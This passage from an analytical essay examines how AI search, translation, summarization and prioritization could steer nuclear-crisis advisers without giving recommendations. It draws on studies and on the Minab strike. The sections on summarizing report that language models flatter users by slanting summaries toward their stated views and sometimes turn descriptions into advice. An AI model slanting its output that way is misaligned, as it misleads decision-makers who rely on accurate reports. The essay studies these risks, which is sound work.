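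The number of people who took the favored side rose by a relative 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 percent in the three experiments. In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people in the two biased groups (about 50 percent) chose the favored side before searching, and 155 (63 percent) chose it afterward. About 38 percent of the people in these groups noticed that the results were slanted. Changing the order of the pages was enough to move roughly one person in eight. This closely fits the definition of steering, because the underlying facts stayed the same.

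Recent studies have added AI-written text to the results page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary at the top or in the middle that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. Attitudes moved toward the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries at the top moved attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

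Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, gave 483 people a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on the same topic. Those who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more than those who began with the search page. Attitudes changed less on highly controversial topics, and less when the material opposed the position in question. They found no sign that knowledge of AI, intellectual humility or enjoyment of hard thinking affected how much people's attitudes changed, though the study was exploratory and could have missed a modest effect.

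None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts or presidential advisers. The review in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) concludes that prominent viewpoints mainly sway people without strong prior opinions. A president's advisers usually have strong opinions about a nuclear rival, but they are less likely to have a settled view on whether three launchers at one base are part of a drill. Advisers also have more reason than a paid volunteer to ask what else is in the file, if they have time. It is reasonable to expect ranking to affect advisers somewhat, probably less than it affected the participants, but these results can't be used to estimate how much.

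### An outdated record and the strike on Minab

A search can also work as designed and return information that is no longer true. On February 28, 2026, a strike during the war with Iran hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The school building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and that a US official thought an intelligence error had probably caused the strike. The New York Times (2026) cited people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, who said the target data that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, still labeled the school a military target. Just Security also reports that the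 inquiry traced the mistake to outdated intelligence and found American forces likely responsible.

The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the entry. The imagery in use was reportedly seven years old. Its age can't be the whole explanation, because commercial photographs from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field, according to American press reports relayed in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

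AI's part in the strike is much less clear. According to the same September press reports, Pentagon investigators blamed overreliance on AI along with faulty intelligence and old images. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to flag outdated or inconsistent entries. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor itself judged that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. The Decoder describes Claude as part of Maven, but this does not establish that Claude or any other language model handled the school's record.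 As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

If Bloomberg is right, the information-only rule would have forbidden the recommendation but would not have corrected the record. An officer who only searched the target database would still have found the building listed as a naval facility. Agahi similarly treats the strike as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. But Minab also supports the case for better search, because a system that covered both the target database and the analyst's tool might have found the 2019 note, which the human reviewers had missed for years.

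Likewise, the satellite operators' warning in report 11 of the crisis file could easily be in a separate maintenance system. The president's staff would then see the heat reading in report 6 and have no reason to question it. They might also assume, as some people at Central Command reportedly did, that the software had checked for such conflicts.

### What a translator has to settle

Translation raises the same kind of problem within a single sentence. The original may leave open whether the speaker is making a threat, what would trigger it and how firmly it is meant, and the target language may force the translator to decide. The German word *wenn* can mean "if" or "when", so a government that says what it will do *wenn* foreign troops arrive may be treating their arrival as a possibility or as something it already expects.

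Mistranslating a statement about resolve can reverse its meaning. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) records a history question in which "without resolve" became "with decision" in Slovenian. Some sentences are ambiguous even in the original language. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) gives a Chinese sentence in which a daughter complains either that her mother is harsh or that her mother won't put up with the daughter's harshness, depending on the scope of a negation. An intercepted remark about which side had broken an agreement could be ambiguous in the same way.

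The rival's word for "readiness" in report 7 can also be translated in different ways. "Bring the crews to readiness" sounds like the step before a launch, while "begin the practice alert" sounds routine. The choice will affect how the advisers interpret the fuel trucks and the heat signature, though neither translation is a recommendation to act.

### The dispute over *mokusatsu*

A famous story about mistranslation concerns the first use of a nuclear weapon. In July 1945 the Allies demanded Japan's unconditional surrender, and Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki said that the government would *mokusatsu* the demand. In the usual version of the story, told in "Mokusatsu", an essay from a 1968 journal of the US National Security Agency, Suzuki meant that he was withholding comment, but news agencies reported contempt, and angry American officials decided to drop the bomb. The essay faults the unknown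 translator for not adding a note that the word had a second, milder meaning.

Naimushin (2021), in *Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations*, calls the story a myth and traces the claim of a mistranslation to a 1950 article by Kazuo Kawai. In the full statement, Suzuki also found no important value in the demand and promised to "resolutely fight for the successful conclusion of this war". A translator at the Japanese news agency Domei and another working for the US government both rendered the word as "ignore". The dictionary entry at the head of the 1968 essay includes the sense "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity", but Naimushin found that the publisher added this sense only in 1954. A translator who looked the word up in 1945 would have found "ignore" and "treat with silent contempt".

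Domei's translator did remember Suzuki answering "no comment" and later said he should have used that phrase, but the promise to fight on is hard to explain away. American leaders were also reading decoded Japanese diplomatic messages that summer, and Wiley notes in *The Uncertain Summer of 1945* that even these were by no means the sole basis for their decisions. The case is therefore poor evidence that one word can start a nuclear attack.

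The *mokusatsu* case is better evidence for the value of context. The rest of Suzuki's statement largely settles the meaning of the disputed word, and a retriever that returned only the passage containing *mokusatsu* might omit the rest. The essay's advice to flag a second meaning is also sound without its historical account. Its other example is a report that a Cuban farmer had "placed a bomb" near the fence of the American base at Guantanamo, when the Spanish could also mean that he had installed a pump.

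### One word for deterring and compelling

The Chinese term *weishe*, a central term in nuclear strategy, is a current example. English-speaking strategists distinguish between deterrence, which uses a threat to stop an opponent from doing something, and compellence, which uses a threat to make the opponent do something. *Weishe* covers both. The encyclopedia of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as quoted by Cheng, defines a strategy of *weishe* as displaying or threatening force "in order to compel an opponent to submit".

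Translators usually render the Chinese term *weishe* as "deterrence", which sounds defensive. In *Understanding Weishe*, Rice (2025) argues that the best English word depends on the context, and mostly leaves the term in Chinese. Rice's list of *weishe* activities, taken from a 2020 PLA textbook, ranges from exercises and higher alert levels to information attacks and military strikes meant as a warning. An adviser who reads that China is preparing "deterrence activities" probably won't picture a missile strike. "Coercive activities" would cover that possibility, but it might make an ordinary exercise sound like aggression.

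Specialists with plenty of time still disagree about whether "deterrence" is the right translation of *weishe*. A 2024 Brookings essay offered three possible interpretations of Xi Jinping's October 2022 call for a strong "strategic *weishe*" force system. Xi may have wanted better protection against the United States, a wider set of tools for coercing neighbors, or more status for China's missile force. "Deterrence" would be a mistranslation only in the second case. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy* points out that a professor at a Chinese military university applied the same phrase to American forces, which complicates that reading. The professor may have been accusing Washington of coercion, but the phrase may just be the standard name for such forces.

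Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, in The Star's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024), also points out that the two countries define deterrence differently. An agreed dictionary would help, but The Diplomat (2016) noted that an official glossary of nuclear terms leaves out this distinction. A model that always writes "deterrence" would follow normal practice, but its readers would not learn that the term could have been translated differently.

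### How language models translate political text

Researchers have measured how models translate political speech, though none of the studies here tested threats between nuclear powers. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o read speeches from the European Parliament and predicted how each speaker would vote. It was right 84.2 percent of the time with the original speeches and 78.1 percent with its own translations. Its score on a combined measure of misses and false alarms fell about eight points for votes against a proposal and five for votes in favor, so translation made opposition somewhat harder to recognize than support, relative to the original speeches.

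Loss of tone may be part of the reason. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) found that model translations cluster around a neutral style and are rarely as polite or as rude as native writing can be. Standard quality scores tended to agree with one another but hardly tracked this loss, so a ministry could test a translation model, see good scores and miss the problem. A more neutral translation probably makes an angry message look calmer, which may be welcome in a crisis, but it could also hide a real warning or the unusual courtesy a government uses to signal that it wants a way out.

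Some speakers also get better translations than others. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had five models translate European Parliament speeches in all 420 directions between 21 languages. For each direction they ranked eight party groups by translation quality, then added up the ranks. The large parties of left and right ranked better overall than the outsiders. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) offers an explanation by reporting that a model translates a party's texts worse when its base version, not yet trained to follow instructions, assigns them a low probability. Lerner and Yvon's models were fairly small, and the best current ones surely translate better overall. But a hostile government's official phrasing may also be rare in the training text, and a crisis staff most needs accurate translations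 of that government's messages.

Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, studied how models handle ambiguous requests. They asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour" without naming a language, and collected 15,680 responses to prompts in 17 languages. The models mostly picked a language without asking which one was meant. When they did not pick English, they most often picked Russian. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification more than the others. The task is artificial, and another model sorted the responses, but the differences between models suggest that developers can train a model to point out ambiguity, and that a buyer should not assume they have.

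### Human searchers and interpreters

People make all of these choices too. A human researcher decides where to look and stops after finding enough, and a summit interpreter has a second or two to choose between "if" and "when". People failed to update the record at Minab, and human translators chose "ignore" in Suzuki's case. If these choices amount to steering, then intelligence staffs have always steered their presidents, and it would be odd to object only when a machine does it.

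This reply is right about the choices, so no standard can require search or translation to be free of judgment. People don't reliably flag doubt either. The 1968 essay describes a hypothetical colonel who shouts at a translator to drop the two meanings and supply one answer for the Joint Chiefs, and it says that many translators hide ambiguity because they fear looking incompetent. A model has no career to protect, but it will probably still give a single answer if the colonel asks for one.

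The first difference is independence. An American and a Japanese translator both wrote "ignore" in 1945, and their agreement was evidence for that translation because they worked on opposite sides of a war. Shanahan's worry about agencies that share a model also applies to translation. If three agencies all got "readiness" from the same model, the second and third translations would add almost no evidence that the word was right. A staff could reduce this problem by using models from different developers, though models trained on much of the same text may share mistakes.

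Accountability also differs between people and models. An adviser can ask an interpreter how sure she is and learn over the years how far to trust her. A model can answer the same question, but its explanation may not reflect how it produced the translation. A model's searches are easier to review, however. Staff can save the query, the ranked results and the passages just below the cutoff, and can rerun the search with the opposite question, whereas few people could say afterward which documents they had skimmed and put aside.

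A machine would need only seconds to search the crisis file again for signs of an exercise, group the three reports traceable to the informant, and print "practice alert" beside "readiness". A human staff with an hour left before the president's meeting might have to skip all of these steps. The information-only rule allows them but does not require them, so a system that returned only the five attack reports and a single translation would also comply.

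## Summarizing: what is kept, dropped and reworded

Even if the president's staff have all twelve reports in the crisis file and a sound translation of each, they will need something shorter to take into the meeting. Summarizing a text usually changes it more than searching or translating does, because most of the source has to be left out.

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source. An abstractive summary restates the source in new words, and language models normally write this kind when asked for a summary. Copying prevents some mistakes, such as changing "claims" to "confirms", but the choice of sentences can still slant the summary. Suppose report 12 reads, "We have no radio traffic for six hours. Our receiver failed." An extract containing only the first sentence would quote the report accurately but suggest that the rival had gone silent.

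Abstractive summaries involve more operations. The writer selects facts, merges reports that seem to make the same point, and replaces particulars with broader terms, as when "fuel trucks" becomes "activity". The writer also rewords expressions of confidence or doubt and must put the material in some order.

### Two accurate summaries of one file

Every sentence in the following two invented summaries is true to the crisis file.

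> Summary A: Four reports, one of them from an allied intelligence service, state that crews at the base have orders to prepare a launch. Satellites have recorded signs of activity at three launchers, and an intercepted order tells the crews to come to readiness. Six hours of radio traffic are missing. The rival has announced a military drill, but nothing rules out an attack.

> Summary B: The rival has closed airspace for a military drill, and the same unit held one in the same week last year. In an intercepted conversation, officers discuss how umpires will score the crews. Other reports mention fuel trucks and an alert order, both normal in a realistic drill. A single informant claims that the crews have orders to prepare a launch, but nothing confirms that an attack is coming.

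An adviser who reads only summary A will probably want to discuss raising the alert level, while one who reads only summary B will probably want to wait. Neither summary recommends anything, so an inspector looking for recommendations would pass both.

| Operation | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Omits last year's drill, the umpires and the faulty infrared satellite | Omits the heat reading, the faulty infrared satellite and the radio gap |
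| Merging | Counts the informant's claim as four reports | Counts it as one |
| Generalizing | Turns fuel trucks and a heat reading into "activity at three launchers" | Turns the order to come to "readiness" into "an alert order" of a normal kind |
| Rewording of uncertainty | "State"; "nothing rules out an attack" | "Claims"; "nothing confirms" an attack |
| Ordering | Opens with the launch orders | Opens with the drill |

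Both summaries leave out report 11, on the satellite's false heat readings. In B this does little harm, because the heat reading is missing too. In A it means that the third launcher rests entirely on a sensor known to be faulty. Summary A also mentions the missing radio traffic without the receiver fault that explains it. (A formal argument about prioritizing shows that selection alone can decide a choice.)

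The difference in merging probably matters most, and it is also the hardest to check. Report 4 names no source, so if the model was given only the twelve reports, "a single informant" would be a guess, though a correct one. A more careful summary might read "at least three of the four reports come from one informant", which is longer and less striking.

### Claims that become too broad

Researchers have measured some of these operations separately. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) ran the largest test of generalizing, reported in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They checked whether the summaries turned a finding about the people in a study into a claim about a whole category, moved a past-tense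 result into the present tense, or turned a description into advice.

The first two changes would matter in a crisis. A satellite photograph shows that fuel trucks stood beside two launchers when it was taken. If a summary says "fuel trucks are standing beside the launchers," that may no longer be true an hour later. If it says "the rival is fueling its missiles," it generalizes from two launchers at one base to the whole arsenal.

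Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the models summarized those abstracts, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 31, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them draw broad conclusions more often. ChatGPT-4o rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24. A ministry therefore can't assume that asking for accuracy will help, and would have to test the instruction on the model it plans to use. Setting the randomness of the output to its minimum worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower than at a common higher setting.

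These rates probably overstate the practical harm. Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening as a fault, whether or not the evidence justified it, so changing "was associated" to "is associated" counted as much as omitting a limit on who had taken part. Newer models have also replaced all ten that were tested, but age alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because most of the newer models in the test did worse than the older ones. The gap between Claude and Llama suggests that a developer's training choices matter a good deal.

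The change from description to advice bears directly on the information-only rule. When asked simply to summarize, four of the older models turned description into advice in 1.5 to 3 percent of their summaries, and advice into description in 2 to 5 percent. For example, where an abstract reported results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in heart patients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". A summary of a crisis report could likewise change "the evidence is consistent with a higher alert level" to "a higher alert level should be considered". A model limited to summarizing may therefore occasionally break the rule without being asked for advice, though the failure is visible in the text.

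### Changes of tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured whether summaries keep the overall tone of their source. Averaged over models from five families, summaries changed the tone in 26.42 percent of cases and gave extra weight to the beginning of the text in 10.12 percent. This extra weight could matter in a crisis file, where the first report may come first only because it arrived first.

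An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives separate figures for four models. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted the mismatches. In 1,000 broadcast interviews the mismatch rate was between 22 and 26 percent, but full reversals between positive and negative made up less than 1 percent. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral, and somewhat more interviews went from negative to neutral than the reverse. Some of these may be borderline texts that could have received either label. The usual change was mild and often made the text calmer, as machine translation also does.

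Instructions did not reliably fix this problem either. The researchers told one small model, Llama 3 8B, to be unbiased, to leave out no portion of the text and to keep its sentiment. On product reviews, the rate of changed tone barely moved, from 14.5 to 15.2 percent, while the share of summaries that favored the beginning rose from 7.0 to 22.9 percent. Most of the models in both versions of the paper were small or old, including GPT-3.5, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a current model. The increase in summaries favoring the beginning is a better reason for caution, because staff who tested only for tone would have missed it.

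*Soft Deception by Design*, a field study of AI summaries of hotel reviews, found that the summaries were more positive than the reviews, by an average of 0.23 on the study's sentiment measure. The gap was larger for poorly rated hotels and for hotels with few reviews. A nuclear crisis file also relies on few independent sources. It isn't known whether models depart further from the evidence when there is little intelligence, or in which direction, but this would be easy to test with invented files.

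### "Likely", "possible" and "unlikely"

Intelligence reports often express uncertainty through a word or short phrase, and people disagree about what these terms mean. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey medians of 70 percent for "likely" and "probably", 75 percent for "we believe", and 20 percent for "unlikely" and "we doubt", though individual answers varied widely.

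Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate eleven expressions of probability from 0 to 100, ten times per expression. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly matched people's. But they gave "possible" an average of about 51, against about 37 in older studies of people, and most of them also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" somewhat higher than people do.

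If a model estimates an even chance of an attack and writes that one is "possible", an adviser may take that to mean roughly one in three. The adviser would then think the danger lower than the model had estimated, even though neither the wording nor the estimate was wrong. The summary could print the number beside the word, but the number might not be reliable.

A second test checked whether each model used the words consistently. The researchers gave the model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 missed by 15 points, and Llama 3 8B missed by almost 28, which is worse than it would have done by answering 50 every time. Large recent models handle these words fairly well, but an agency that prefers a small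 model for its own isolated computers should not assume that the small model will too.

These tests used words on their own, so they do not show whether a model summarizing a report will keep or replace the word "possible". Petridis and colleagues cite a more relevant experiment by Belem and others, in which models gave the same probability word a higher number when it was attached to a statement they took to be true. This effect was much larger than in people. A model trained on text that portrays a rival as aggressive might therefore interpret an analyst's "possible" as stronger than the analyst meant.

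Summaries can also lose doubt that the speaker expressed informally. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about health. Shortening tended to remove conversational hedges, which made formal expressions of uncertainty stand out more, though the effect varied with the shortening method. In a crisis file, an analyst's "we assess with low confidence" might survive while an informant's "from what I heard" or an officer's "I suppose" disappears. The informant's hedge matters more here because four reports depend on that informant's account.

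### Summaries that lean toward the person asking

A request for a summary may not be neutral. The officer may mention a theory when asking, or the model may have a record of the officer's earlier questions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers call it sycophancy when a model adapts its output to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested something close to this with 200 rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. They had two models, o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarize each ruling for a judge, for lawyers on either side and for no specified reader. Summaries for defense attorneys and for lawyers in private disputes contained fewer of the relevant facts than summaries for judges. Three people with Swiss legal training rated the summaries of ten rulings. They judged all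 of o1's summaries for the defense to be favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than a fifth of its summaries for the prosecution.

This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because the models were largely following their prompts. The lawyer's prompt required arguments supporting the client and rebuttals of the other side, while the prosecutor's required attention to evidence on both sides, as Swiss law does. An automatic measure, the share of favorable facts that a summary included minus the share of unfavorable ones, also showed only small differences. With GPT-4o as the judge, summaries for the defense leaned toward the defense by 1.2 percentage points, and summaries for no particular reader leaned that way by 4.7 points.

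The legal test still resembles a request that an officer is likely to make. An officer who writes "I'm making the case for a higher alert level, please summarize the file" has asked for information, and a helpful model will probably return something like summary A. The officer may then forward the summary without the request. Cho and colleagues warn that models could infer a user's role from past conversations and slant their summaries without being told to, although their experiment did not test this.

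*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) did examine the information models have about a user. Stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in several models, but added context did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, so the problem isn't inevitable. It may also be simple to avoid in this setting, because a crisis system doesn't need to store who prefers which theory.

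Newer test schemes also cover forms of sycophancy that don't require open agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omitting caveats and matching the user's apparent certainty as examples. *FIGS* (2026) has a category for answers that open with the user's favored conclusion and mention the constraint only later, which leaves anyone who stops reading early with the wrong impression. Summary A includes the drill but puts it last. If an officer who feared an attack had asked for that summary, its ordering might belong in this category.

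### Effects on readers

A slanted summary counts as steering only if it is likely to change what the reader chooses. Alessa and colleagues tested this with 70 people, who read either product reviews or summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, summary readers said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, against 52 percent for those who read the original reviews. The gap is 32 percentage points, though the paper describes it as 32 percent more likely. The researchers had picked reviews whose tone the models had changed drastically, for example from negative to positive. The result therefore shows how much a badly distorted summary can influence a shopper, and it cannot be combined with the 26 percent figure to estimate the effect of ordinary summaries.

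*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of summaries A and B, because the summaries it tested were factually accurate. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans accounts of a 1919 strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some people read Wikipedia's account, and others read one that GPT-4o wrote in its default style or with a liberal or conservative slant. They then answered questions on related issues, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

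Average opinion stood at 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries shifted opinion by 0.14 standard deviations and the deliberately liberal ones by 0.28, which are both small effects. Wikipedia is only one account of events, so the 0.14 doesn't measure how far the default summaries moved readers from the truth. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but thinks they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. A staff that reads one model's summaries for several days is in that position, though nobody in the experiment read more than two summaries.

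Placement made a larger difference in Wang, Goyal and colleagues' *First Impressions* (2026). The 278 participants rated products on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description. They rated them again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and after reading four of the reviews, with the summary coming either before or after the reviews. The researchers used real Amazon summaries and made a matching version of each with the opposite verdict. Summaries moved ratings toward their verdict by about 0.9 points when people read them before the reviews and about 0.4 points when they read them after. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, perhaps partly because the seller's description had left ratings less room to rise than to fall.

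When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews had more influence and could overturn a first impression from the summary. This supports attaching the twelve reports, provided someone reads them. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summary had influenced them more. An adviser's sincere statement that "I only used the summary for orientation" is therefore weak evidence of how much the summary influenced them.

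The same paper cites an experiment by Govers and others in which AI summaries made polarized online discussions look balanced. Merging could cause the same fault in a crisis summary. For example, "Reports differ on whether this is an exercise" sounds fair but omits the shared informant and the broken satellite.

### From shoppers to presidential advisers

The participants in these studies were shoppers, members of the public and readers of history. None of them had classified files or faced a decision that could kill anyone. Advisers know more about the subject and can send an analyst back to check. In the experiment on health topics by Xu and colleagues, summaries that stressed benefits changed people's attitudes less if they already knew the topic, but familiarity made no detectable difference when summaries stressed harms. If that pattern held for nuclear advisers, expertise would help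 more against false reassurance than against false alarm, but one study of health topics is not enough to rely on.

Other differences point the opposite way. An adviser may lack the time or clearance to open the original reports, whereas a shopper can scroll down to the reviews. Several people may also condense a summary in turn, each working from the previous version. These studies did not test the hardest part of the crisis file, which is noticing that four reports come from one informant. A model could do well on a scientific abstract and badly on twelve conflicting reports, because an abstract is a single text whose authors have already reconciled their evidence.

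Human summaries also have a poor record. For example, analysts wrote the one-sided daily intelligence briefs on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. The models look better when compared with the tired officer who would otherwise do the work.

Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, describe a US Pacific Air Forces team that used a language model to summarize incoming mission reports for commanders, which takes several people weeks by hand. They also cite studies in which models summarized news articles about as well as people did, and initial results that suggested the same for long documents. A clinical study that Peters and Chin-Yee discuss rated summaries from the best adapted models above human ones for completeness and correctness. All of these results came from older models, and current ones can read far more text at once.

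Peters and Chin-Yee dispute the clinical result. They compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The two findings are compatible, because a summary can include more of the results and still state each one too broadly. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts, and the human writers were specialists who were not under pressure to brief a president. A fairer test would compare a current model with staff officers who have an hour to summarize a file of contradictory reports.

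The model's summary would very likely be more complete than an officer's. The model can mention all twelve reports in a minute, including the satellite operators' notice, which a hurried officer might skip. The evidence doesn't settle which of them would be better at merging reports or wording doubt. Caballero and Jenkins, who broadly favor military uses of language models, warn that invented content in a summary could be catastrophic if it informs senior decisions. Summary A contains nothing invented, so a check for fabricated facts would not flag it.

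As with searches, an officer could ask for two summaries, one making the strongest accurate case that the file points to an attack and the other that it points to an exercise, and give the advisers both. They would read about 130 words instead of 65 and see at once that the same file supports either account. They might also ask why one summary mentions four reports and the other a single informant.

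## Prioritizing: how selection can settle a choice without a recommendation

An adviser who receives two opposed summaries of the crisis file still has to decide which to read first, and whether anything in them is urgent enough to interrupt the president. Staff or software often make part of this decision in advance by flagging a report, putting it at the top of a list or marking it "high confidence". The information-only rule does not mention such prioritizing, and no summary can avoid it entirely, because one item has to come first.

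### How the US warning system sorted its signals

The US missile warning system sorted evidence in this way long before language models existed. Its satellites can register other sources of heat, in the atmosphere or on the ground, as rocket motors. The system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overloading its operators with irrelevant signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), called finding that balance "a continuing problem".

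Officers at four command posts sorted the signals in three kinds of conference call. In a missile display conference, they reviewed ambiguous data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president. In 1979 the officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. They held four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 and had never held a missile attack conference.

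At each level, someone judged whether the evidence was strong enough to pass upward. Together, these judgments determined which events a president could respond to, though none of them was advice to a president.

### The threshold behind a flag

Every flag has a threshold, because some amount of evidence has to be enough to raise it. Signal detection theory, the statistical study of telling a real signal from noise, has a rule for where to put the threshold. Report an attack when

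P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | no attack) > [P(no attack) / P(attack)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if an attack were under way than if none were. The right side is the odds against an attack before the evidence came in, multiplied by the relative harm of the two possible mistakes.

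The rule comes from comparing expected losses. If p is the chance of an attack given the evidence, reporting one has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm, and staying silent has an expected loss of p times the loss from a miss. Reporting is better when p / (1 − p) is greater than the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. By Bayes' theorem, p / (1 − p) equals the odds of an attack before the evidence times the likelihood ratio, and rearranging gives the rule.

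Suppose officials start by thinking there is one chance in 1,000 of an attack. The odds against it are 999 to 1, so if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evidence must be more than 999 times as probable under an attack as without one. If they think a miss would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio of about 100 is enough.

| Relative cost of the two mistakes | Required likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack at the threshold |
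|---|---|---|
| False alarm ten times as bad | 9,990 | 91 percent |
| Equally bad | 999 | 50 percent |
| Miss ten times as bad | About 100 | 9 percent |
| Miss a hundred times as bad | About 10 | 1 percent |

The right row depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how much that harm matters, so sensor data cannot determine it. A programmer who sets a cutoff by trial and error, without considering those harms, has still chosen a row. The threshold therefore contains a value judgment, even if the flag reads only "possible attack".

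The right row also depends on what people do when they see the flag. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. On June 3 and 6, a faulty computer chip produced such indications, and crews started their engines. SAC then raised the threshold by telling the duty officer to first compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors under most conditions. Hart and Goldwater still defended sending out the crews as prudent. Starting an engine is easy to reverse and a bomber has only a few minutes to escape an attack, but the same threshold would be reckless for a missile launch.

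The starting probability also changes in a crisis. If advisers already think there is a 1 in 20 chance of an attack, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 is enough to flag the file when the two mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a claim like the informant's is three times as probable if an attack is coming as it is otherwise. A program that treats reports 1 to 4 as independent multiplies four 3s together to get a ratio of 81, which puts the chance of an attack at 81 percent, so it would flag the file. A program that treats the four reports as coming from one source keeps the ratio at 3, which puts the chance at about 14 percent, so it would not.

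Ranking hides the threshold, because the reader sets it by stopping partway down the list. Ranking also requires a common scale for very different reports. Report 1, the informant's claim, is grave but uncertain, while report 11, on the false heat readings, is dull but almost certainly true. Sorting by gravity puts report 1 near the top and sorting by reliability puts report 11 there, so a program that sorts by "importance" has to weigh gravity against reliability.

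### What "high confidence" refers to

Suppose a sensor detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and gives a false alarm on only one quiet day in 1,000. Its likelihood ratio is 990. If the chance of an attack was one in 1,000 before the alarm, it is slightly below 50 percent after it. An engineer could honestly label the sensor "high confidence," and a reader could easily conclude that an attack was nearly certain.

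Odom (1979) describes a similar case in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, addressed to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, Odom, who was Brzezinski's military assistant, was connected to a warning conference. One of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left.

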